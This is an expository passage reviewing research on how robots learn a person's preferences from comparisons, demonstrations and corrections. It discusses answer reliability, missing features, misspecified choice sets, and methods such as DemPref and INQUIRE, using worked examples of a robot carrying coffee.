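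Suppose a partner can't decide on half of the close pairs and is right 80% of the time on the others. If they had to guess whenever they couldn't decide, only 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of their answers would be right. This is a good reason to offer an "about equal" button. Kadokawa and colleagues add that two gaits can look quite different and still be hard to choose between, for example because both are bad.

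Timing the answers would probably not be a reliable way for a robot to detect near ties without a button. People ought to hesitate when they have no strong preference, but in *ResponseRank* (2025), response time was only a weak sign of how strongly people preferred one text to another. Adjusting for each person's usual speed and the length of the texts made very little difference. The signal would probably be weaker still in a kitchen, where a partner may take ten seconds to answer because they are rinsing a plate.

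The researchers suggest that people may skim longer texts. A partner could likewise watch only the first few seconds of a long clip before going back to the plates. Short clips avoid this, and those in *CLARIFY* (2025) lasted 1.5 seconds, but the people judging them were the study's own researchers, who knew the tasks well.

A short clip can leave out the result. If it ends while the robot is still carrying a cup down the hall, the partner could judge the carrying so far or where the robot seems to be heading. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this ambiguity with a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A clip where it detours for a coin can have a higher total than one where it drives sensibly towards the goal but doesn't get there before the clip ends, and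 people could reasonably prefer either.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could change which of these judgements people made while the reward stayed the same. Training people worked well. Rewording the question requires nothing extra of the partner and also had some effect, though it was significant only in certain settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the kinds of judgement they had been taught, perhaps because it was too tiring.

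Comparing behaviours gets harder with more features, because the person has to weigh the features against each other. Merker and colleagues' participants found it significantly easier to choose when the robot told them which feature to focus on. Not everyone liked being told, though. One participant was unsure how much that feature should count against the others, and another enjoyed balancing them.

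### How much can a robot learn in a minute?

A busy partner cares more about the total time teaching takes than about how much the robot learns per question. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) treated people's time as the limited resource. They displayed a simulated robot's possible states on a map and let people label whole regions of it instead of making one comparison after another. The robots performed much better for the same labelling time, but the method helps only when someone can sit down at a screen.

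In the study with the keyboard-controlled arm, the researchers chose the numbers of queries and demonstrations so that a simulated learner would do about as well with one demonstration and 15 queries as with five demonstrations. In that task, 15 queries were therefore worth roughly four demonstrations.

Fifteen answers take 105 seconds at seven seconds each, the faster of the two averages reported earlier, so queries would save time if a demonstration took longer than about 26 seconds. Based on the times from Vanc and colleagues' cable task, queries would be much faster than joystick demonstrations but no faster than hand guidance. If the partner also had to wait 45 seconds for each query, queries would save time only if a demonstration took more than three minutes.

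The numbers come from different tasks and people, and the exchange rate comes from a simulation, so the break-even point could easily be off by a factor of two. It would also change with the partner's reliability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found in simulation that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when they were not. This was true even when people were equally reliable at both.

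The quick, middling and careful carries from earlier show the same reversal. Suppose the weight on speed could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot either asks the partner to choose between the quick carry and the careful one, or lets them demonstrate any of the three.

| β | Gain from comparing (bits) | Gain from demonstrating (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

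A very reliable partner picks the middling carry only when it suits them best, so the robot learns something from that choice. An unreliable partner often picks it by accident, so the robot learns almost nothing. When the robot asks for a comparison, it can leave that option out.

The table assumes the same β for both methods, but people may be much worse at steering than at choosing. If the partner compares with a β of 10 and steers with a β of 1, the comparison is worth about 40 times as much as the demonstration.

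### Steering an arm and putting a cup on a shelf

The seven people who compared paths across coloured tiles also gave demonstrations, using controls that the researchers had deliberately made slippery. As intended, their demonstrations were much less reliable than their comparisons. The experiment shows how a robot should allow for poor demonstrations, but not that demonstrations are usually poor.

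Whether demonstrations are poor depends on the task. To demonstrate carrying a full cup with a seven-joint arm, a person has to control the cup's path, speed and tilt at once. Racca's dissertation points out that people often have to be experts at teaching a robot as well as at the task itself. The case for comparisons is strong here because they avoid the physical work, and the partner can recognise a level cup without being able to keep it level with the arm.

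If a robot needs to learn which shelf the cups go on, its partner can put one there in about two seconds, without having to steer the robot. The partner was probably going to put the cup away anyway, and can choose any shelf in the kitchen. A comparison query would show only two shelves, and both could be wrong.

How easy a demonstration is doesn't fully explain whether people prefer to give one. Koppol and colleagues' participants preferred judging existing captions to typing their own, even though typing a one-word caption is about as easy as demonstrating gets. Yet they preferred flying the lander themselves, which is harder than typing but possibly more fun. The alternatives to demonstrating also differed, since judging a caption is quicker than watching two landings.

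Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, expects the best method to depend on what the robot has already learned, the situation in which it asks, and the time or effort the answer takes. His system estimates how much information each method would provide, and can also consider the person's time and effort. In the shelf task, a robot that did so would nearly always let the partner demonstrate. But seeing where the partner puts the cup doesn't show how fast the gripper should carry it there, so the robot may still have to ask about speed.

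## When do a partner's answers mislead the robot?

Even if the robot asks about speed, and the partner watches both clips and answers honestly, the robot can still learn the wrong objective. It learns from the answer which path the partner prefers, but it has to infer why, using assumptions about what partners care about, what they were choosing between and how often they make mistakes.

### A concern the robot can't measure

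The robot scores paths on speed and on how level the cup stays. This partner cares about neither and only wants to keep coffee away from the new carpet, but the robot has no feature for the carpet. The robot asks the partner to choose between the dash and the slow, level carry from the earlier example. The dash happens to go round the carpet and the slow carry crosses it, so the partner picks the dash. With β at 1, two such answers make the robot 98% sure that its partner cares about speed, even though both answers were truthful. The robot will then take the fastest route even when that route crosses the carpet.

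Answers can mislead a robot that doesn't know every feature its partner cares about. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with a robot arm and 500 simulated people. The people cared, to varying degrees, about the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference queries. A robot that knew all three features did better than any other in the test. A robot that knew only two got worse as the answers came in, and ended up behaving worse than it had after the demonstration alone. It interpreted every answer as information about those two features, even when the person had chosen based on the third.

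Mehta and Losey's alternative has no list of features. A neural network scores each position of the arm directly, and it learns from a demonstration in three steps:

1. The robot makes many slightly bent copies of the demonstrated path.
2. It trains the network to score the original above the copies, on the assumption that the person could have moved that way and chose not to.
3. It trains two more networks in the same way from different random starting points, and asks about pairs of paths on which the three disagree.

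With a preference query, the robot trains the networks only to score the chosen path above the other one. A robot trained this way did better than the robot with a missing feature but worse than the one that had all three features, so a list of features is worth having if it is complete.

Demonstrations have the same weakness. In another of their experiments, simulated people taught a robot by demonstrating a task once and then correcting its arm 19 times. A feature-based robot that knew only the distance to the goal interpreted every correction as being about that distance. It had significantly higher regret than the neural network on two of the three tasks (keeping away from a laptop and keeping a cup upright), but the difference was not significant on the third (staying close to the table). Observation should be no safer, because a robot with no feature for carpets will also misread a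 partner who walks round one.

A robot can sometimes notice that its model of what the person wants is missing something. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates β along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the estimate of β falls, and the robot learns that it doesn't understand what the person wants. In the paper's example, someone keeps pushing the robot's arm down towards the table, but the robot has no feature for height.

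The same idea works for comparisons, but only if the questions vary in the right way. Suppose the robot asks about a fast path and a level path ten times, and the carpet lies under the fast one in five of them. The partner avoids the carpet each time, and so picks each kind of path five times. To a robot that models only speed and levelness, this looks like guessing. If it initially gave β = 0 and β = 1 equal probability, it would now give β = 0 a probability of 99%. But if the carpet had been under the level path every time, the partner would have picked the fast path all ten times, and the robot would have detected no problem.

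A low β can also mean that the partner isn't paying attention. Conversely, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has so many possible objectives that one of them roughly fits any single input. The robot then needs more, and more varied, input to expose the problem, though asking the partner for a reason is probably quicker.

### Alternatives the partner never considered

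A person's choice can mislead a robot that is wrong about the options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this problem and gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed its flashy packaging. The shopper never saw the cheaper packet beside it, which holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes they compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

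In one study, researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed they had picked from another. The researchers measured the loss as how much worse the robot performed than one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's belief usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. But the average loss was 2.059 for the worst kind, compared with 0.228 for the next worst. A few very large losses, up to 24.7, account for most of that higher average.

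In the worst kind, only the robot is considering the best route, and the person is also considering routes that the robot is not. Suppose the door to the hall is locked, so the partner can either carry the cup straight across the carpet or squeeze past the laptop. They choose the carpet. The robot doesn't know about the locked door and hasn't thought of the gap by the laptop. It thinks the partner chose the carpet over a clean hall, so it concludes that they like coffee on the carpet. In one of the simulations, the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava.

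If the robot had known about the gap by the laptop, it would have inferred that the partner was also avoiding something. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots err towards assuming a large set of options. This reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. The average loss of 0.228 comes from cases where the robot's set contained every option the person was considering, plus a better route the person hadn't considered. The earlier example of the stiff arm, which the partner could move only slowly, is one such case.

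This problem can affect both observation and demonstration, though Freedman and colleagues tested it only with demonstrations. A preference query largely avoids it, but the robot doesn't know whether the partner looked at both options. Someone who looks up from the sink after the first clip and sees only the second is in the same position as the peanut shopper. The robot can at least wait until the partner is facing the screen, or offer a replay button.

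With the other two channels, a robot sometimes gets a clear warning. If the partner does something that was not on its list, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. If the choice is on the list, the robot gets no such warning. They suggest that it could check unlikely choices with the partner, for example by asking whether the partner could have used the hall.

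### What good behaviour can't teach

Suppose a safety filter stops the robot from showing any path that tilts the cup by more than ten degrees. A cup that is three-quarters full doesn't spill at that angle, so the partner has no reason to care about tilt and always picks the faster path. The robot concludes that tilt doesn't matter, which is true of every path it has shown. But its reward function has a single weight for tilt, so it applies the same weight to a path that tips the cup by forty degrees.

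If the same filter governs the robot's actions, this mistake stays hidden. It becomes dangerous when someone loosens the filter or fills the cup to the brim.

Merker and colleagues warn about such filters and cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who in *Position* tested three general-purpose reward models, which are programs that score how well a robot does a task from a video of it. They checked how often each model ranked a pair of real robot videos in the same order as a person who had already rated them. The rankings matched 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, when guessing would give 50%. In another video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models still gave it high scores.

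Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few failures because laboratories avoid causing them and often discard the ones that happen. To test this, they gave one of the models, based on GPT-5, examples of bad behaviour. Descriptions in words made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The researchers chose those scores to match people's preferences in the same collection of videos, which may have inflated the improvement.

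None of these models learned from comparisons restricted by a safety filter, so the study supports the warning about filters only indirectly. It is more directly relevant to demonstrations, since one of the models learned from a large collection of expert ones. Observation also rarely shows a robot what to avoid, because few people spill coffee on purpose. The robot can partly make up for this by considering what the person could have done but didn't, as in Jeon and colleagues' rug example, but this again depends on having the right list of alternatives.

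The robot can detect this problem without its partner's help by checking whether a plan's tilt falls outside the range it has shown the partner. It can treat such a plan as untested, however high the plan scores, then show the partner a simulated spill and ask about it.

A question can also be too narrow because the robot has told the partner what to look at. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, explanations that named the feature helped over the first few queries, but then the learned reward got worse. Every answer was about that feature, so its estimated weight kept growing. The method limits the total size of the weights, so the others shrank, and no answer corrected them. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot widen its explanations as it learns, but they haven't tested this.

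### Careful answers and careless ones

The robot's estimate of β determines how much weight it gives each answer. The table uses the earlier choice between the dash (A) and the level carry (B), with the robot starting at 50/50.

| Partner's real β | β the robot assumes | How sure the robot is after one "A" | How sure it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 73% | 99.8% |

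In the second row, the robot treats a careful partner as a careless one, so it needs six answers of "A" to become as sure as it should have been after one. The first row is worse, because this partner gives the wrong answer 27% of the time, and a single wrong answer leaves the robot almost certain of the wrong objective.

Such a robot will also let one mistaken answer outweigh good evidence. Suppose the demonstrations have made it 90% sure that the partner wants a level cup, and the partner then picks the dash by mistake. With the correct β of 0.5, the robot would still be 77% sure of this. If it assumes that β is 3, it becomes 98% sure that the partner wants speed.

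*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found the same asymmetry in simulations with comparisons, demonstrations and an emergency stop, where overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The paper explains that if the partner never makes mistakes, their true objective fits their answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. If they do make a mistake, its probability under the true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, a partner who wants a level cup would pick the dash 12% of the time if β is 1, but only 0.2% of the time if it is 3. If the partner picks the dash by mistake, a robot that assumes β is 3 will therefore strongly favour other objectives that make that choice more likely.

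The paper therefore recommends guessing a low β when in doubt. A low guess is a disadvantage, however, when the robot can choose between kinds of feedback. In one simulation, people compared very reliably and demonstrated very badly, but the robot assumed that β was 1 for both. As a result, it undervalued comparisons and learned less than a robot that knew the right values.

A single β may be wrong even if it is right on average, because attention varies from one question to the next. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that answers affected by limited attention can lead a robot to learn the reverse of the true reward. Suppose the partner gives speed a weight of 1 and a level cup a weight of 0.5. The robot asks two questions many times over and assumes that β is always 1:

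- In one question, the first path is one point faster than the second and equally level. The partner is paying attention and picks the first path 73% of the time.
- In the other, the first path is one point faster and also one point more level. An attentive partner would pick it 82% of the time. This partner is rinsing glasses, so their β drops to 0.5 and they pick it 68% of the time.

The partner picked the better path most of the time in both questions, but chose the faster path less often when it was also more level. The robot therefore learns a weight of −0.25 for a level cup, and from then on it prefers to tilt the coffee.

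A robot can measure someone's real β by assigning them a reward to pursue, as in the coloured-tile study from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In that study, using the measured β made little difference for comparisons but helped with demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot chose between comparisons and demonstrations. A wrong β therefore also harms learning from demonstrations, probably more than learning from comparisons if the arm is awkward to control. It should also harm learning from observation, since the robot uses the same formula to interpret a partner who is hurrying or distracted.

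Another option is to learn β from the answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a learner that infers a person's weights together with the pattern of their mistakes, without being told what form the mistakes take. This method doesn't require assigning the partner a reward, but the robot has to learn more from the same answers.

Some mistakes don't fit any value of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training chatbots from people's choices between replies, argues that a fixed β treats every mistake as random noise when many are systematic. In the simulations with demonstrations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they consistently overestimated their chances of a good outcome. A partner who always thinks the cup is emptier than it is will answer consistently, so the robot will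 have no reason to doubt the answers.

### Preferences that change with the situation

A partner's truthful answer can mislead the robot if their preferences change afterwards. Suppose the partner compares clips of the quick carry and the careful carry before dinner. They give speed a weight of 0.4, so the careful carry is worth 0.76 to them and the quick one 0.54. Two hours later, the guests are waiting for dessert and the partner gives speed a weight of 0.7, so the quick carry is now worth 0.72 and the careful one 0.58.

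Circumstances can change how much a feature matters even when the person's values stay the same. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. The robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot, though the person values safety equally whether it is hot or cold. A robot that doesn't take the heat into account is missing a feature, and it will misread answers in the same way as the robot that couldn't measure the carpet.

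To learn these effects, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues have the robot show its partner two situations and ask in which one it better respects a feature, such as distance from a laptop. A cup close to the laptop may be fine if it is empty but not if it is full. The robot learns from the answers how to adjust each feature to the circumstances, and then learns the weights from ordinary preference queries. In simulation, it needed about a tenth as many ordinary queries as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, but it first had to ask 100 questions about a single feature, or 300 about three.

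Twelve people then taught the robot how close a utensil could come to a person or a stove, depending on its sharpness and the heat. They answered 100 questions about each feature. Their ratings of what the robot had learned rose with the number of questions but levelled off after about 50. Six of the twelve had roughly the same preference for distance from a person, while the other six had five different preferences between them. A robot could start from the common preference, but it would be wrong about half of this small group.

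These participants taught the robot in a session of more than an hour, with no other work to do, so the study doesn't show whether answers about images on a screen still hold in the middle of a job. They may not, because the images leave out the noise of the arm and how it feels when it passes behind you with hot coffee. A demonstration given in a quiet moment may also not reflect what the partner wants during the job. Observation during the work is more current, but a robot that watched its partner on a slow day could still be wrong about what they want on a busy one.

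A change of preference first shows up as answers the robot didn't expect, but old evidence may outweigh them. If the robot has heard ten answers in favour of the careful carry and weights them equally, it will need ten equally strong answers the other way to return to 50/50. It can give old answers less weight, but then it loses useful evidence about a partner who hasn't changed. It can also record the circumstances of each answer, such as how full the cup was and whether guests were waiting, and rely most on answers from similar occasions. If the partner has begun to hurry back and forth with the plates, the robot has good reason to doubt the answers they gave earlier on the sofa.

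## Should demonstrations and comparisons be combined, and in what order?

A demonstration can give the robot a rough idea of everything its partner wants, but it may be clumsy or leave something out. An answer to a comparison is often more reliable but gives at most one bit of information. So it seems sensible to use both, starting with the demonstration. For example, the partner could guide the arm to the sink once with a cup in the gripper, and the robot could then ask for comparisons to settle whatever is still unclear.

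DemPref, a method from *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, does this, and Bıyık and colleagues later improved it. It has four steps:

1. The partner gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The robot starts with all weights equally likely and shifts its belief towards weights under which the demonstrations score well: b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · Σφ(ξ_D)), where the sum runs over the demonstrations.
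3. It uses this belief to choose a preference query. The original version chose by volume removal, and the later one chooses by information gain.
4. It updates the belief with the answer and returns to step 3. The later version stops when even the best question would cost the partner more than it is worth.

Step 2 keeps only the numerator of the noisy-choice formula, a shortcut with the drawback described earlier. Bıyık and colleagues also give demonstrations little weight, usually setting β_D to 0.02, compared with 1 for answers.

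### What one demonstration saves

The original paper tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. After one demonstration and ten answers, the robot's estimate was as accurate as after 30 answers alone in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions.

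These figures are rough. The researchers repeated each condition only eight times, and they describe runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation. The robot also chose its questions by volume removal, and a demonstration might have replaced fewer questions if the questions had been better.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one in the landing task and, for roughly the first ten questions, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three were worse than one but still better than none. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with a robot arm, and that several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights. They recommend using one demonstration.

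They also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in later questions. The robot shows two new trajectories beside it, the person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question then includes at least one reasonable option. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, after a poor demonstration, the robot learned more from ten of these questions than from 25 ordinary ones. After a good demonstration, it learned about as much from ten as from 20 ordinary ones.

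### Fifteen people and a Fetch robot

In the paper's user study, 15 people, six of whom had worked with robots before, taught a Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person tried two methods, one using five demonstrations and the other, DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then performed the task in a slightly different scene. Participants thought it did better when taught with DemPref, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

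After learning from demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal because it had given too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test scene, the block was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching, so staying away from the block scored better than reaching the goal.

Both methods would have done about equally well with a simulated person, so the difference with real people suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones, which fits their complaints about the keyboard controls. The study shows that 15 questions are a good replacement for four of the five demonstrations. But nobody taught the robot with questions alone, so the study can't show whether the remaining demonstration helped. The evidence that it helps comes from simulations.

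### Does the demonstration have to come first?

Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that a robot learns at least as much when the demonstrations come before the questions as when they come after. The partner chooses what to demonstrate, so a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot chooses its own questions and can ask better ones after seeing the demonstration.

Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to questions chosen after seeing D, and q̃ the answers to questions chosen without it. I(w; …) is the information that these give about the weights. The proof has three steps:

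1. I(w; D, q*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q* | D). The total is what the demonstrations give plus what the answers add.
2. I(w; q* | D) ≥ I(w; q̃ | D). Questions chosen with D in mind add at least as much as questions chosen without it.
3. I(w; D) + I(w; q̃ | D) = I(w; q̃, D). This is the total for a robot that asks first.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from the standard rule for adding up information, provided that answering questions doesn't change how the partner demonstrates. Step 2 holds for a single question, because the robot picks the one with the highest expected gain given D. It also holds for a robot that plans the best sequence of questions, since that robot could still ask the questions it would have asked without D. But DemPref chooses questions one at a time, and step 2 can fail when a robot chooses several questions this way.

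Suppose a partner wants the robot to carry the cup either quickly or slowly, and either through the hall or across the carpet. The partner cares equally about speed and route, and the four combinations are equally likely. When they guide the robot's arm, they get each of these right 75% of the time. The robot can ask two questions, which they always answer correctly.

If the robot asks before the demonstration, it asks about speed and then about the route, and it knows everything.

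If the partner first demonstrates a quick carry through the hall, the robot becomes 56% sure that they want both speed and the hall. The most informative single question now tests both preferences together. The robot could offer a quick trip through the hall that spills a few drops, or a slow trip across the carpet that spills none. Only a partner who wants both speed and the hall would accept the drops. This question is expected to provide 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for asking about speed alone. But if the partner rejects the quick trip, three combinations remain, and one more question can't always settle which is right.

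| Order | Demonstration (bits) | First question (bits) | Second question (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Demonstration first, then the best single question each time | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.80 |
| Demonstration first, then speed and route | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.00 |

So the theorem does not hold for a robot that chooses its questions the way DemPref does, although the loss here is small and a third question would recover it.

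Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that choosing questions greedily by information gain has no theoretical guarantee. The 95% guarantee mentioned earlier is therefore unreliable when each question depends on the previous answers, because it requires questions to become less useful as answers come in, and some become more useful.

The loss can be much larger in theory. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, construct problems with n hypotheses where a greedy strategy needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best one. In these problems, the tester only needs to find which group the true hypothesis belongs to, much as a robot may only need to know which carry to use. Some tests reveal nothing about the group individually but identify it when combined, so a greedy strategy assigns no value to starting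 with them.

If the answers contain no errors and the aim is to find the exact hypothesis, choosing questions greedily is always close to optimal. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) shows that this remains true with noisy answers, as long as the hypotheses can still be distinguished well enough.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order in simulation, with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks. The robot asked 15 questions and received one demonstration, either before or after them. Demonstrating first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference, especially after only a few questions. The researchers used just one demonstration because with more, the order would have had very little effect.

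In a joint task, if the partner's hands are full when the robot starts work, the robot can ask them to compare behaviours first and get the demonstration later with little loss.

### When the demonstration is misleading

The proof also assumes that the robot has the right model of how people demonstrate. The information in the proof is the amount the robot expects to gain under that model. If the model is wrong, a demonstration can make the robot more certain but less accurate.

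Changing the order doesn't fix this. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the same probabilities in either order, the same demonstration and answers lead to the same belief. The order only affects which questions the robot asks, and a misleading demonstration can lead it to ask the wrong ones.

Suppose the partner was concentrating on keeping the cup level and happened to pass close to the laptop each time. The robot becomes 95% sure that they don't mind coffee near the laptop. At 50/50, it would have expected to gain 0.47 bits from a question like the earlier choice between the dash and the level carry, but with options that differ in distance from the laptop instead of levelness. At 95%, it expects to gain only 0.10 bits, so it will probably ask about something else. When it does ask about the laptop, it needs two answers that contradict its belief before it considers it more likely that the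 partner does mind.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues try to correct the belief before the robot asks anything. They start by summarising what the robot learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights. They then sort the features into three groups and treat each differently:

- Keep what the demonstrations showed about features the person attended to.
- Flatten the belief about features the person neglected, so that every value of those weights is equally likely.
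- Shrink the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

They find the neglected features with the method from Merker and colleagues' earlier paper, which measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. They find the irrelevant ones by asking a language model ten times whether a typical person would care about each feature, and taking a majority vote. The more votes against a feature, the more tightly the robot holds its weight near zero.

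The table shows the correction with made-up numbers for a robot carrying a cup, where eight of the ten votes called the apple irrelevant.

| Feature | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (attended to) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to the laptop (neglected) | −0.3 ± 0.1 | Any allowed value |
| Distance to the apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

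The robot then chooses questions by information gain as usual, and most of them are about the laptop because most of its uncertainty is now there. Setting a low β_D, as in DemPref, can't focus the questions this way, because it weakens the good evidence about uprightness as much as the bad evidence about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues tested the correction on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. Each task had four features that mattered and four that didn't, and the simulated demonstrators neglected one or two of those that mattered. The correction was compared with the standard method, essentially the later version of DemPref, which used the uncorrected belief. Averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features, the correction raised reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four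 questions in the stove task, when the demonstrators had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding false evidence about the neglected ones. Aiming the questions at the neglected features without correcting the belief wasn't enough either. Using the bell curve without any correction was worse than the standard method.

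The correction depends on correctly identifying which features the person neglected. If the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature, it discards good evidence and does worse at first, until the person's answers replace that evidence.

### Telling the partner what to look at

Merker and colleagues tested the corrected belief together with the explanations described earlier, in which the robot names the feature it is unsure about. Twelve people answered questions under four conditions, with and without the correction and with and without the explanation. Each task had ten questions, and the robot had to learn about distance to the laptop in one and distance to a person in the other.

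The correction and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward on its own, and by about the same amount (p = 0.976 for the difference). Using both improved it by more than the two separate improvements added together.

Participants understood the purpose of the questions significantly better with explanations. But they didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly. The correction had no detectable effect on their workload. This is unsurprising because it only changes which questions the robot asks.

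In simulation, the explanations were less successful. With two neglected features they made little difference, and with one they eventually made the reward worse. When the robot explained its questions but kept the uncorrected belief, it did worse than the standard method in every setting, because the answers were only about the neglected features and so didn't correct the false weights on irrelevant features.

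Yet in the study with people, explanations helped even with the uncorrected belief. This is probably because people find it hard to weigh all the features at once, which the simulated partner could do without help.

The study's design favoured the method in two ways. The robot always had the correct list of neglected and irrelevant features, and the demonstrations came from a simulated demonstrator who ignored one feature completely, while participants only answered questions. A real partner might pay some attention to the laptop, in which case flattening the belief would discard some useful evidence.

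The researchers also tested some of the learned behaviour on a real arm, which was meant to carry a knife through a kitchen while keeping clear of a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed noticeably closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the correction. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, both methods worked about equally well, because the available trajectories pointed the knife in many directions and so provided plenty of useful comparisons.

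### Choosing the channel at every step

DemPref fixes the order in advance. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose at each step what kind of input to request. It can ask for a demonstration, show a trajectory and ask for a correction, offer two trajectories to compare, or show one and ask whether it is acceptable. The robot finds the request of each kind with the highest information gain, then chooses the best of those four requests.

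Fitzgerald and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with up to 20 requests each. When they ignored cost, the robot made these choices:

| Task | What the robot asked for |
|---|---|
| Controlling a simple moving system | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| Arranging a pizza | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| Landing a spacecraft | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
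| Estimating eight numbers (no demonstrations allowed) | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 requests, then comparisons |

In the three tasks where demonstrations were possible, the robot therefore chose nearly the same order as DemPref, though no one had prescribed it. It also usually requested only one demonstration, as the original DemPref paper recommended.

The researchers assigned an effort score of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to an accept-or-reject question. The robot then asked more accept-or-reject questions. These came at the start of the moving-system task, in the middle of the number-estimation task and throughout the landing task.

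However, the robot divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so costs matter less than they appear to. A demonstration has four times the cost of an accept-or-reject question, but the robot will choose it if it gives 1.86 times as much information. This threshold also depends on the units, and would fall to 1.35 if every cost were ten times as large. If the robot divided by the cost itself, a demonstration would have to give four times as much information, whatever the units.

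On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than a version of DemPref with three demonstrations and than robots that used only one kind of input. Its advantage was clearest when every request had to start from the same situation. Someone who demonstrates repeatedly from the same starting point will probably do nearly the same thing each time, so the second and third demonstrations add little. But DemPref also chose its questions by volume removal, while INQUIRE used information gain, so some of the difference may come from better questions rather than from switching between kinds of input.

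All the teachers in these tests were simulated and made no deliberate mistakes, and the robot assumed the same β of 20 for every kind of input. With a real arm, the robot would probably ask for too many demonstrations from someone who chooses well but steers badly. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each kind of input its own β.

### What the partner would rather do themselves

INQUIRE accounts for how much a request would teach the robot, but not how often the robot will use what it learns. A partner gains little by teaching the robot to handle a gravy boat if there is only one on the table.

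In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that plans over the whole list of jobs. For each object, it can ask the person to demonstrate a skill, say how they want the object handled, or do the job themselves. The researchers compared it with a robot, modelled partly on INQUIRE, that chose requests by information gain. In a simulation with 15 objects to put away, the assigned costs were 100 for a demonstration, 20 for a preference question, 80 for a job done by the person and 10 for a job done by the robot. Planning ahead reduced the average total cost from 974 to 840.

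The robot that used information gain asked for a demonstration and a preference for every kind of object, averaging 6.9 of each. The robot that planned ahead averaged 4.1 of each and left 2.8 objects to the person. When the penalty for a demonstration was 200, it left 13 of the 15 objects to the person and asked for almost no teaching.

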